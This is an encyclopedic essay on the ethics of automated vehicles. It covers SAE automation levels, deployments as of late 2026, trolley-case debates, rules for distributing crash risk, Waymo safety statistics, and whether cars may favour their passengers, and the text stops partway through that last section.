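# Automated vehicles and the ethics of human control: four perspectives on what matters

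## How driving is shared between people and machines, and the ethical questions this raises

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Examples range from a family car that keeps its own distance from the car in front to a taxi with an empty driver's seat. The ethics of automated vehicles concerns how they ought to behave in traffic and what the people who design, sell, use and regulate them owe to everyone else on the road. Most of these questions have different answers for different vehicles, because the answers depend heavily on what the human in the car is still expected to do.

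### The SAE levels

Engineers and regulators usually describe that human role with a scale from 0 to 5, published by the engineering body SAE International. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the scale on the "dynamic driving task", which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing the destination. Emergency braking does not count as driving automation, because it acts only for an instant and does not change the driver's job.

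| Level | What the human must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Drive | A car whose only aids are emergency braking and lane keeping assistance |
| 1, driver assistance | Drive, with continuous help on either steering or speed but not both | A Mercedes with only its adaptive cruise control switched on, which holds a gap to the car ahead |
| 2, partial driving automation | Watch the road constantly and correct the system, which steers, brakes and accelerates | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
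| 3, conditional driving automation | Nothing while the system drives, but take over when it signals | Mercedes's Drive Pilot, on sale in Germany from 2022 and since withdrawn |
| 4, high driving automation | Nothing, within the conditions the system is built for | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5, full driving automation | Nothing, anywhere a person could drive | None exists |

The levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can move between them several times on a journey. They describe the role the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is neglecting that role but is still the driver.

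The scale does not rank systems by skill. Mercedes has replaced its level 3 system with a level 2 system that changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights in town. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* recounts that the level 3 system began in Germany as a system for dense traffic at up to 60 km/h. The level 2 system does far more of the driving but, unlike the level 3 system, requires the driver to keep watching the road.

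Most of the ethical problems arise from that difference between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the driver has to watch, and has to act without waiting for an alert. At level 3 the person in the driver's seat need only be able to notice a takeover request, the system's signal that the human must resume driving (the standard's term is "request to intervene"). The standard's earlier edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), compares this to noticing a fire alarm ringing, which does not require having watched the alarm. Suppose a level 3 system is driving in a motorway traffic jam and reaches a crash scene it cannot get round. It issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person takes the wheel and steers past.

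A level 4 system cannot rely on anyone in this way. If something goes wrong, it must be able to bring the car to a safe state by itself, for instance by parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the same vocabulary, classifies trips as well as vehicles and their features, and its wording on trips is clearer than the standard's. On some trips you will need to drive, if prompted, to stay safe, and on others only to reach your destination.

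Carmakers tend to describe the division of driving in terms of responsibility. Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's chief technology officer, says in InsideEVs' *Mercedes' Answer To Tesla FSD Requires Hands On The Wheel* that at level 2 "you are responsible" and that at level 3 the car is. The SAE standard is meant to be descriptive rather than normative, and it assigns driving tasks without assigning responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether a car or its software can be responsible for anything, and what the law requires at each level is a separate question.

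A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work, such as roads, speeds, weather and time of day. The American version of Drive Pilot, for example, worked on approved highways, in suitable weather and daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Reaching the edge of that domain is an ordinary reason for a takeover request.

A silent failure is a system error that comes with no warning to the human. The reviewer in Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* experienced one in November 2026, in a large Mercedes with hands-free motorway driving switched on. The car failed to detect another vehicle coming up fast in the left lane, so it gave no warning and began to pull out in front of it, and he had to grab the wheel. At level 2 the driver is there to catch such errors, and SAE International does not class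 a passing lapse as a system failure if it stems from the design's inherent limits. Silent failures are more awkward at level 3, because quite possibly nobody is looking when the software misses an obstacle. At that level, SAE International expects the person to notice a broken steering part that drags the car sideways, but not a defect that gives no obvious sign.

The term "dual-mode vehicle" has two meanings. In the SAE standard, it means a car that can make a complete trip either with a conventional driver or with no driver. Philosophers and engineers who write about human control use it more loosely, for any car that a person and an automated system can take turns driving. The looser sense is more useful in ethics because the difficulties arise when control passes between the person and the system, whether or not the car could have made the whole trip alone.

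### On the road in December 2026

Supervised systems are by far the most common. Tesla's is the best known, and Elon Musk told shareholders on 3 December that 1.7 million customers had paid for it, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026). Although it is called Full Self-Driving in America, it is a level 2 system. The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* reports that Tesla began rolling out a version for city streets in China on 4 December, and that the system is called Tesla Assisted Driving there because regulators had requested the name change.

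The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. It calls the product driver assistance and holds that the driver remains responsible. Eleven other EU countries have since accepted that approval, and member states may vote on 15 December on extending it to the whole EU. In November the Dutch authority approved some changes Tesla had requested. Drivers could previously set the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, and one of the changes lowered that maximum to 10%. So even a level 2 product, with a human nominally in charge of everything, includes someone's decision about how much danger is acceptable.

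BMW and Mercedes have both dropped the level 3 systems they sold in Germany, which let the driver watch a film or read a book in slow traffic. BMW's system worked at up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes's eventually reached 95 km/h. BMW blamed weak demand but is still developing the technology (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Mercedes says it came to "regret" rushing the technology (Bierenkoven, *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*), though it is still working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h. An expensive option that works only on certain roads at low speed is hard to sell, which probably explains the withdrawals better than any flaw in the idea of level 3.

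China is cautiously moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the country's first two level 3 models. According to UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*, a Changan saloon may use the system at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing, and a BAIC Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing. The carmaker BYD now has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, as TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports, but a test permit is still some way from approval for sale.

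So far, driverless cars, meaning cars that carry passengers with nobody on board expected to drive, operate as taxis. Cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Amazon's Zoox are an everyday sight in San Francisco. Baidu and Pony.ai operate in Beijing. Tesla runs driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, and on 2 December it expanded their territory to 690 square miles, about 4.6 times Waymo's area in the city, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, called the fleet tiny. In California, Tesla's taxis still carry a human safety driver, so the state treats the service like a chauffeured car, as Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) explains.

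Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of roughly 7,000 commercial driverless taxis worldwide in 2025. The number has surely grown since, but it is small compared with Tesla's 1.7 million customers. For now, the typical person in an automated vehicle is a driver who must watch a system do most of the driving.

Nobody knows how long that will last. Musk says Tesla owners will be able to stop supervising worldwide in 2027, subject to government approval. In April he had said customers would "probably" get this before the end of 2026. Burzer expects level 4 in Mercedes's own production cars only after 2030.

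### Four questions from 2019

For a long time, the ethical debate had little to do with how people and machines share driving. Its standard thought experiment was the trolley case, in which harm is unavoidable and someone must choose who suffers it. For example, a car's brakes fail, and it can either hit three pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) write that early reflections centred on such fictional emergencies, which captured much of the public's attention, while other scholars were writing about risk, fairness and responsibility.

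*Four Perspectives on What Matters for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, Evans, Thornton, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) starts from two criticisms of the crash debate. The first is that the debate failed to deal with the kinds of risk and uncertainty that real collisions involve. Trolley cases leave these out, because everyone knows exactly who will die. The second is that the debate overlooked morally relevant facts peculiar to automated vehicles. Neither criticism requires giving up trolley cases altogether, and Keeling (2019) defended their relevance in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*.

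The paper's four perspectives can each be put as a question:

- Risk and uncertainty: how much danger may a car impose, and on whom, when nobody can be sure how a manoeuvre will turn out?
- Partiality towards passengers: may a car give the interests of the people inside it more weight than those of the people outside?
- Value sensitive design: whose values should shape the car's behaviour, and how can designers find out what those values are and build them in?
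- Meaningful human control: how can people stay in control of a car, and responsible for what it does, when they are not the ones operating it?

The four perspectives differ in kind and are not rival theories. Partiality is one possible answer to part of the question about risk, namely who should bear it. Value sensitive design is a method for collecting people's values, but it leaves open what to do when those values clash. Meaningful human control concerns the people behind the car more than the manoeuvre itself. A car might pass every cyclist at a decent distance and still not be under meaningful human control, if nobody understood why it did so or would take responsibility if it passed too close.

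According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, this last perspective assumes that humans and their institutions, not hardware and software, should remain ultimately in control of driving and morally responsible for it. The controller need not be anyone in the car. They set two conditions for this control. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The second, tracing, requires that any dangerous event can be related to a human being who was in a position to understand the system and answer for it. They also think automation shifts the demands on people and sometimes creates new ones, rather than simply taking work away. The supervising driver of 2026 is a fairly clear example.

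### A car behind a cyclist

Most driving involves no emergency, but it still raises the four questions. For example, a car may be stuck behind a slow cyclist on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic and a solid centre line, which drivers usually may not cross to overtake. The car can stay behind the cyclist. It can wait for a gap in the traffic and cross the line to pass at a wide distance. Or it can squeeze past within its own lane, which respects the marking but leaves the cyclist very little room.

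Whatever the car does, probably nobody gets hurt. But each option shifts small risks between the cyclist, the passengers and the people in oncoming cars, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable to save a few minutes. The passengers gain most of that time, so the choice raises a question of partiality even though no one's life depends on it. The cyclist did not buy the car and most likely had no say in how close it may come. The passengers want to keep moving, the cyclist wants space, and the authority that painted the centre line wanted drivers to stay on their own side of it. It isn't obvious which of these reasons the car should follow when they conflict.

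The level of automation changes who faces the decision. The level 3 systems sold so far would seldom meet the cyclist, because they work mainly on motorways and expressways. In a level 2 car, the person at the wheel is still the driver. If the system starts to pull out, that person has perhaps a second or two to judge whether it has detected a gap or missed an oncoming van. In a driverless taxi, the passengers can only watch, and how much room the cyclist gets depends largely on choices engineers made long before the trip.

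## Risk and uncertainty: how much danger a car may impose, and on whom

A car that passes half a metre from a cyclist will usually hit nobody. But if a whole fleet passes that close every day, some cyclists will get hurt, and if the fleet swings out wider, a few more people in oncoming vans may get hurt instead. Designers have to choose between the two without knowing how any single pass will turn out. Much of the early philosophical work set that uncertainty aside and studied trolley cases, whose relevance to real driving then became disputed.

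### The dispute over trolley cases

In 2016 the transport researcher Noah Goodall and, separately, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids published papers sceptical of comparing automated-car crashes to trolley cases. According to Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, all three objected that a trolley case assumes known outcomes, while the people who program cars can only estimate what might happen and how bad it would be. Goodall wanted to focus on risk management instead. In 2018 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued for studying mundane situations, such as how hard a car should brake before a crossing when a pedestrian might step out.

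Keeling sorted the objections into four arguments and rejected all of them as reasons for ignoring trolley cases.

According to the Not Going to Happen Argument, trolley cases are relevant only to dilemmas in which harm to someone is unavoidable, and automated vehicles will not face such dilemmas. Himmelreich argues that a car going slowly enough to make a considered choice can probably avoid the crash, while a car going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose between victims. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall adds that if the brakes work and a crash is already unavoidable, braking hard is always safer than swerving. A bus that veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge might be a counterexample, but Keeling grants for the sake of argument that trolley cases never happen. He denies that this makes them irrelevant. The ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature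 depend on one another in a wide range of real gases, even though no real gas is ideal. Similarly, a trolley case is supposed to isolate how one feature of an act affects whether the act is permissible.

In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, or it can save them by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Most people would find that far too demanding, so something else seems to matter too, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

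The analogy with physics gives trolley cases slightly too much credit. Physicists have measured real gases and know roughly where the law breaks down, but nobody has done anything comparable for intuitions about skidding motorcyclists. Still, Keeling is right that rarity alone is a poor reason to ignore a thought experiment.

The Moral Difference Argument is harder to answer. Its simpler version is that trolley cases leave out things that matter in real crashes, such as who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling replies that leaving out some relevant features does nothing to make the others irrelevant. The better version comes from Nyholm and Smids, who hold that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the car should take the action *a* with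 the highest value of

Σᵢ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is one way the world might be, cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of confidence that the world is that way, xᵢ is the outcome if the car does *a* in that world, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. Suppose a car approaching a crossing estimates a 2% chance that a pedestrian will step out. Hitting her has a value of −1,000, and braking has a value of −5 whether or not she steps out, because it delays the passengers and may surprise the driver behind. Carrying on has an expected value of 0.02 × −1,000 = −20, so the car should brake. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected value of carrying on would be −1, so the car should keep going.

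A trolley case involves no such weighing. But before probabilities come in, someone has to assign the values −1,000 and −5, and Keeling argues that trolley cases help with this step because they help to identify what makes an outcome bad.

This shows that trolley cases are relevant, but much of the critics' objection stands. The model works well if a 1% risk of killing someone is 1% as bad as killing them. Many people think other things matter too, such as whether the risk falls on one person or many, or whether those exposed to it agreed. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include such facts, but a thought experiment without probabilities can't test them. For example, a trolley case can't show whether a 10% risk to one person is worse than a 3% risk to each of four.

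Several philosophers have written collision algorithms, which take a trolley case as input and return the permissible actions. In the Impossible Deliberation Argument, Himmelreich objects that these algorithms presuppose a car that follows explicit rules, whereas engineers increasingly use neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to collision algorithms, but he defends trolley cases by borrowing a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a procedure for making decisions and a standard that explains which decisions are right. A utilitarian can believe that the best act is the one that produces the most welfare and still advise people to be grateful and kind rather than to calculate. Similarly, a philosopher can tell engineers what matters in a collision without writing the code. Someone else then has to turn the standard into software,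 which is much of the work.

In what Keeling calls the Wrong Question Argument, Himmelreich also argues that because people disagree about moral principles and a car's behaviour needs broad acceptance, society needs a political compromise more than a moral answer. Keeling agrees that acceptance is necessary but denies that it is sufficient, since a majority could accept something immoral. He also objects that treating this as a problem of "social choice", in the economist's sense, would make the right answer depend entirely on adding up individual preferences. That objection may not apply to Himmelreich, who, Nyholm notes, used the phrase loosely and had in mind something closer to democratic deliberation, in which people with different moral views look for terms they can all accept. On that reading, Himmelreich and Keeling disagree less than it seems, and people would bring moral arguments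 to the deliberation, including those drawn from trolley cases.

Nyholm has since softened his view. He now thinks comparing trolley cases with real crashes is almost bound to be useful, if only because working out where the comparison fails shows what matters in real crashes. Any bad analogy is useful in that way, but he seems right to conclude that trolley cases should be one method among several. Neither rarity nor disagreement is a good enough reason to discard them. The critics are still right on the narrower points that a trolley case cannot show how to spread risk and that nobody should install its answer in a car as an instruction.

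### Why every manoeuvre moves risk

An automated car in the middle lane of a motorway has a lorry on its left and a small car on its right. If the automated car moves a few centimetres to the right, it becomes slightly less likely to collide with the lorry and slightly more likely to collide with the small car. In 2014 Google patented a method of adjusting a car's position within its lane in roughly this way. Keeping to the exact middle is also a choice about risk, as is slowing down, which affects whoever is behind.

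In the doctoral dissertation *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel (2024) argues that ethicists and engineers have each considered only one part of risk. Ethicists focused on severity, assuming that the crash was certain and asking who should be hurt, while engineers focused on probability, trying to make crashes less likely. Risk depends on both, and a manoeuvre that lowers one can raise the other. For example, a car that edges away from a full minibus towards a car with one person in it may make a collision more likely overall but reduce the expected number of deaths.

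Human drivers make these steering adjustments too, but haphazardly and each in their own way. A fleet running the same software repeats the same adjustment, which at a large enough scale amounts to a policy about who gets hurt. If the adjustment adds a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the small car, and the fleet makes it ten million times, about ten more small cars will get hit.

Some evidence suggests that such policies affect who gets hurt more than how many people do. *Towards common ethical and safe 'behaviour' standards for automated vehicles* (Papadimitriou, Farah and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation by Mordue and colleagues of a car that could go left, right or straight on. The car was programmed with four different ethical approaches, including egoism, utilitarianism and following public opinion. The utilitarian and public-opinion cars killed somewhat fewer people, but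 total deaths were comparable across all four approaches, while the mix of people who died varied a great deal.

An expert group advising the European Commission took a similar view. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that the group treated crash dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management that needs no special principles. The group also recommended that automated vehicles help reduce the disproportionate risk that some groups of road users already bear. Following this recommendation requires a rule for distributing risk, or at least a way to tell a better distribution from a worse one.

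### Three rules for sharing out danger

The risk to a person is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. If pᵢ(*a*) is the probability that manoeuvre *a* harms person i, and sᵢ(*a*) is how bad the harm would be, then

rᵢ(*a*) = pᵢ(*a*) × sᵢ(*a*)

If death is the only harm considered and is given a value of 1, a person's risk is their probability of being killed. Strictly, this assumes that the probabilities are known. When they are not, philosophers usually speak of uncertainty instead, and most situations a car faces involve both risk and uncertainty.

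Three rules for choosing a manoeuvre then look like this:

- Total harm: choose the *a* that minimises Σᵢ rᵢ(*a*), the sum of everyone's risks.
- Worst-off person: choose the *a* that minimises maxᵢ rᵢ(*a*), the largest risk that any one person faces.
- Equal risk: choose the *a* that minimises maxᵢ rᵢ(*a*) − minᵢ rᵢ(*a*), the gap between the most and the least endangered.

Suppose five people are near the car. Manoeuvre A gives one of them a 10% risk of death and leaves the other four safe. Manoeuvre B leaves that one person safe and gives each of the other four a 3% risk. Manoeuvre C gives all five a 5% risk.

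| Manoeuvre | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk | Gap between highest and lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one person at 10% | 0.10 | 10% | 10 points |
| B: four people at 3% | 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 | 3% | 3 points |
| C: five people at 5% | 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 | 5% | 0 points |

If only A and B are available, the total-harm rule requires A, and the other two rules require B. If C is also available, the equal-risk rule requires C. This is a serious problem for the rule, because all five are worse off under C than under B. A rule that makes everybody less safe for the sake of equality can hardly be sufficient on its own, though equality might still reasonably decide between manoeuvres that are otherwise about equally good.

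The choice between A and B is harder. Fewer people die on average if cars always choose A, but A makes one person face a one-in-ten chance of death so that others face none, which B avoids. The philosopher Derek Leben defends the worst-off rule. In his version, the car compares each person's chance of surviving each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre whose lowest chance is highest. He takes the idea from John Rawls, who thought that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would make the worst position as good as possible.

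It's not clear that they would in this case. Someone who knew only that she was one of the five, with an equal chance of being any of them, would face a 2.0% risk of death under A and 2.4% under B. If she simply wanted to live, she would choose A. She needs some further reason to care about the worst position in particular. Following the rule can also mean many more expected deaths for a very small reduction in the highest individual risk. Given a choice between a 3.1% risk to one person and a 3% risk to each of a thousand, it requires the second, which means about thirty expected deaths instead of 0.031.

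Keeling raises a different objection to Leben, about what a car can know. There is no reason to suppose that the car knows for certain how many people a collision will affect, or therefore that it knows each person's chance of survival. Suppose a child is standing undetected behind a parked van, and B would give her a 12% risk of death. The worst-off rule should then require A, but the car cannot know this. The total-harm rule has the same problem, since the child doubles B's expected deaths from 0.12 to 0.24. Even without a hidden child, that rule's verdict depends on whether the risk to each of the four is above or below 2.5%, and it is hard to believe that any car could estimate risk that precisely in the second before a crash. Keeling's objection therefore counts against using any of these rules as instructions. They are more plausible as standards for judging a design afterwards, over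 many thousands of situations, when analysts can estimate the frequencies.

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) studied what the people exposed to these risks want. They showed a representative German sample a self-driving car travelling between two other road users, and each participant could move the car left or right through 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and it was least likely when the car was exactly in the middle. In most versions, the road users on both sides were cars carrying one to five people, and in some the one on the right was a cyclist.

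The respondents moved the car from the middle, away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two positions for each unit of increase in the ratio of passengers, even when they imagined sitting in the self-driving car themselves. In this set-up both the worst-off rule and the equal-risk rule favour the middle however many passengers there are, so the respondents leaned mildly towards minimising total harm. With a car carrying one person on one side and a cyclist on the other, they gave the cyclist slightly more room, although the difference was too small to rule out chance. None of the three rules would justify the extra room, because a crash would have killed either person. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists might deserve it because they endanger other people less.

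Only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who started the survey passed its two comprehension questions, and moving a picture of a car had no real consequences for them. Even so, the result suggests that the public cares about more than avoiding collisions.

As the suggestion about cyclists indicates, all three formulas also leave out how the danger arose. The total-harm rule gives equal weight to a careful cyclist and a driver who has just run a red light. Nyholm cites the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who argues that a person whose recklessness created a dangerous situation should bear more of the risk of resolving it. The question of partiality is whether the people inside the car should count for more.

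### The safety record of driverless cars

Rules about how to distribute risk would matter less if driverless cars hardly ever hurt anyone. Their record so far is very good, though most of it comes from one company, Waymo. Its analysis covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver, through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. Injury crashes were 93% less frequent for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

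Waymo's researchers calculated the human figure from police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties concerned. They left out freeways, gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo cars drive most, and corrected for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues described the method in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, when Waymo's total stood at 56.7 million miles. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be roughly 74% lower.

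Other limits of the comparison matter more. It does not cover freeways or snow. It counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, so it would miss a collision between two other vehicles trying to avoid a Waymo that had stopped oddly. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Waymo has no comparable crash rate for drivers who are sober and paying attention. The data also show little about deaths alone because, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* points out, the company has not yet driven enough miles to separate fatal crashes from other serious ones.

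The best check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers reported far less. The researchers therefore read the written account of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. Of 736 incidents across all companies, 22% met or might have met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower.

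The independence is only partial, because the mileage data came from Waymo, and no other company publishes enough for a comparison. But the researchers made different assumptions from Waymo's and found nearly the same reduction in injuries. The two analyses differ on how dangerous human drivers are. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards busy streets and adjusts for unreported crashes, while the IIHS researchers averaged over the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Both choices are defensible, and they show how much the benchmark depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. When the IIHS researchers counted crashes of every severity, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco shrank to 35%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but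 it was based on only two crashes.

Small numbers also limit what the study shows about particular groups of victims. It found three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, 1.19 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo might have been much safer for cyclists or several times more dangerous. The company later reported nine injury crashes with cyclists where it would have expected 65. Those figures are far more reassuring, but no outside group has reproduced them. The IIHS sample included no deaths, but at the human rate one would expect only about one in 50 million miles.

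Almost half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, which is one reason so few people got hurt. Teoh and colleagues say this may be a real benefit to the public, but warn that extra traffic from driverless taxis could reduce or reverse it.

All of these results concern Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel. We can learn little from them about other companies' driverless cars, and they don't cover crashes that happen while a driver is supervising the car.

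### Whether fewer injuries are enough

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the American association of state highway safety offices (GHSA), thinks crash data should largely settle whether driverless cars are safe enough. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he says the technology should be judged by data from millions of miles rather than by a single viral video.

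Waymo's crash statistics are a strong argument for letting its cars on the road. Keeping them off until they were perfect would have meant several hundred more injury crashes, and the people hurt would have mattered as much as those in the videos. The statistics are a weaker defence of how the cars behave on the road. A fleet could have 82% fewer injury crashes and still pass cyclists too closely to save its passengers a few seconds. The cyclists could reasonably object, because the fleet could be just as useful and endanger them less. Waymo doesn't treat its crash statistics as proof that its cars are safe enough, and relies on a separate assessment before each software release.

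Total deaths can also fall while the risk shifts to different people. Suppose automated cars cut a town's road deaths from ten a year to two, and both of the dead are people a human driver would have avoided hitting. It matters a good deal whether anyone could have predicted who would die. If the two could have been anybody, everyone in town began the year safer than before, including those two, and each of them had reason to welcome the cars. If both were wheelchair users whom the sensors tend to misread, wheelchair users as a group became less safe so that others could become safer. They can reasonably object to this even though eight fewer people die each year.

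Waymo's breakdown by type of road user is better evidence than its headline figure. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all did better, and there is no sign that Waymo achieved its overall result by shifting risk onto them. But the categories are broad: "pedestrian" covers a child, a wheelchair user and someone lying in the road.

At least one injury of a new kind has already occurred. In San Francisco in 2023, a collision with another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her along the road, probably injuring her further. Most human drivers would have realised that there was a person under the car. In research for his dissertation, Krügel found that people strongly wanted automated cars to detect a collision and respond properly, and would pay for the technology, which regulations at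 the time did not require. A defect like this could persist for years in a fleet with an excellent average safety record, because the circumstances that reveal it are so rare.

Consent is the hardest part. Pedestrians have not agreed to the risks that automated vehicles impose, but they never agreed to the risks from human drivers either, and asking each of them before every journey would put an end to driving. The ordinary arrangement is tolerable partly because it is mutual. Most drivers also walk, so they bear some of the kind of danger they create, and in return they get to use the roads. A company that runs driverless taxis bears none of the physical danger, and an empty car on its way to a customer endangers people who may never ride in one.

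Krügel and Uhl draw on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea that imposing a risk may be acceptable if there is a consensus behind it. They suggest that software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could substitute for that consensus. This seems hasty, because the average of 1,807 answers is not an agreement, and those who lose by it, such as the person alone in the small car, have not accepted the risk. A general reduction in danger can partly substitute for consent, since nearly everyone has reason to want it, but only for people whose own risk has gone down. Identifying them requires more detailed data than any company yet publishes.

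## Partiality: may a car favour the people inside it?

A pedestrian steps into the road in front of a car carrying one passenger. If the car swerves, the passenger has a 5% chance of a serious injury. If it stays in its lane, the pedestrian has an 8% chance of an equally serious one. The total-harm rule counts both people alike, so it requires the car to swerve. Partiality means giving the passenger's interests extra weight. If harm to the passenger counts w times as much as harm to the pedestrian, the car should swerve as long as

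w × 5% < 8%

which means as long as w is below 1.6. A designer who counted the passenger one and a half times would still have the car swerve, and one who counted her twice would have it stay. Over 10,000 such encounters, a weight of 2 would mean about 800 injured pedestrians instead of about 500 injured passengers.

Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asked whether a car should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. Two years later, Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes safety manager, seemed to answer that passengers should be given priority without limit. "Save the one in the car," he said at the Paris Motor Show, and Morris (2016) reported in Fortune that future Mercedes cars would do so even if pedestrians died as a result. Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, quickly claimed that he had been misquoted. Its statement, reprinted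 in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, denied that programmers or automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. Daimler added that it had never decided in favour of occupants and that German law would not permit it to. But Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* quoted the same words from von Hugo, which makes a simple mishearing less likely.

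His reason was more about certainty than loyalty. He argued that if a car can be sure of preventing only one death, it should prevent that one. A car may well be able to predict how its own seat belts and airbags will perform more reliably than what will happen to a pedestrian. If so, an impartial rule could sometimes favour the passenger too. Putting the passenger first is partiality only when an impartial rule would favour the pedestrian. Daimler's reply has its own problem, because a company that refuses to rank lives still has to decide how readily its cars will swerve.

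### Three arguments for favouring passengers

A carmaker takes its customers' money and a taxi operator takes passengers into its care, so each arguably owes these people more than it owes strangers. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, add that a passenger may see the car as her surrogate. She would then expect it to look after her and her family roughly as she would herself.

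In *All things equal*, a 2025 interview study of automated-vehicle experts, eight participants maintained that the pedestrian had never agreed to the risk, however the interviewers varied the number and ages of the victims. One said the occupant "has decided to take the risk of traveling" and the person on foot has not. Another extended this reasoning to children in the car, because their parents had accepted the risk for them. This extension is much less convincing, since a child in the back seat has consented to no more than a child on the pavement.

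Pedestrians also have no seat belt, airbag or steel shell. This matters a great deal, but an impartial rule already accounts for it, because the same impact does more harm to someone outside the car. Pedestrians' lack of agreement is a bigger problem for the argument from special care. A hotel owes its guests a fire escape, but it must not build one that drops burning debris on the neighbours. Similarly, a carmaker's duty to its customers is a good reason to fit better airbags, but only weakly justifies moving danger onto strangers.

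Another argument starts from what human drivers may do. Suppose a driver who did nothing to cause the danger keeps going and kills a pedestrian, because he would have died if he had swerved. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, think the law could spare him punishment, even if he killed several people. He could plead necessity, which generally requires a present danger of serious injury that he did not cause and could not otherwise avoid, and a proportionate response. On this argument, a car that protects its passenger would only be doing what the passenger could have done at the wheel.

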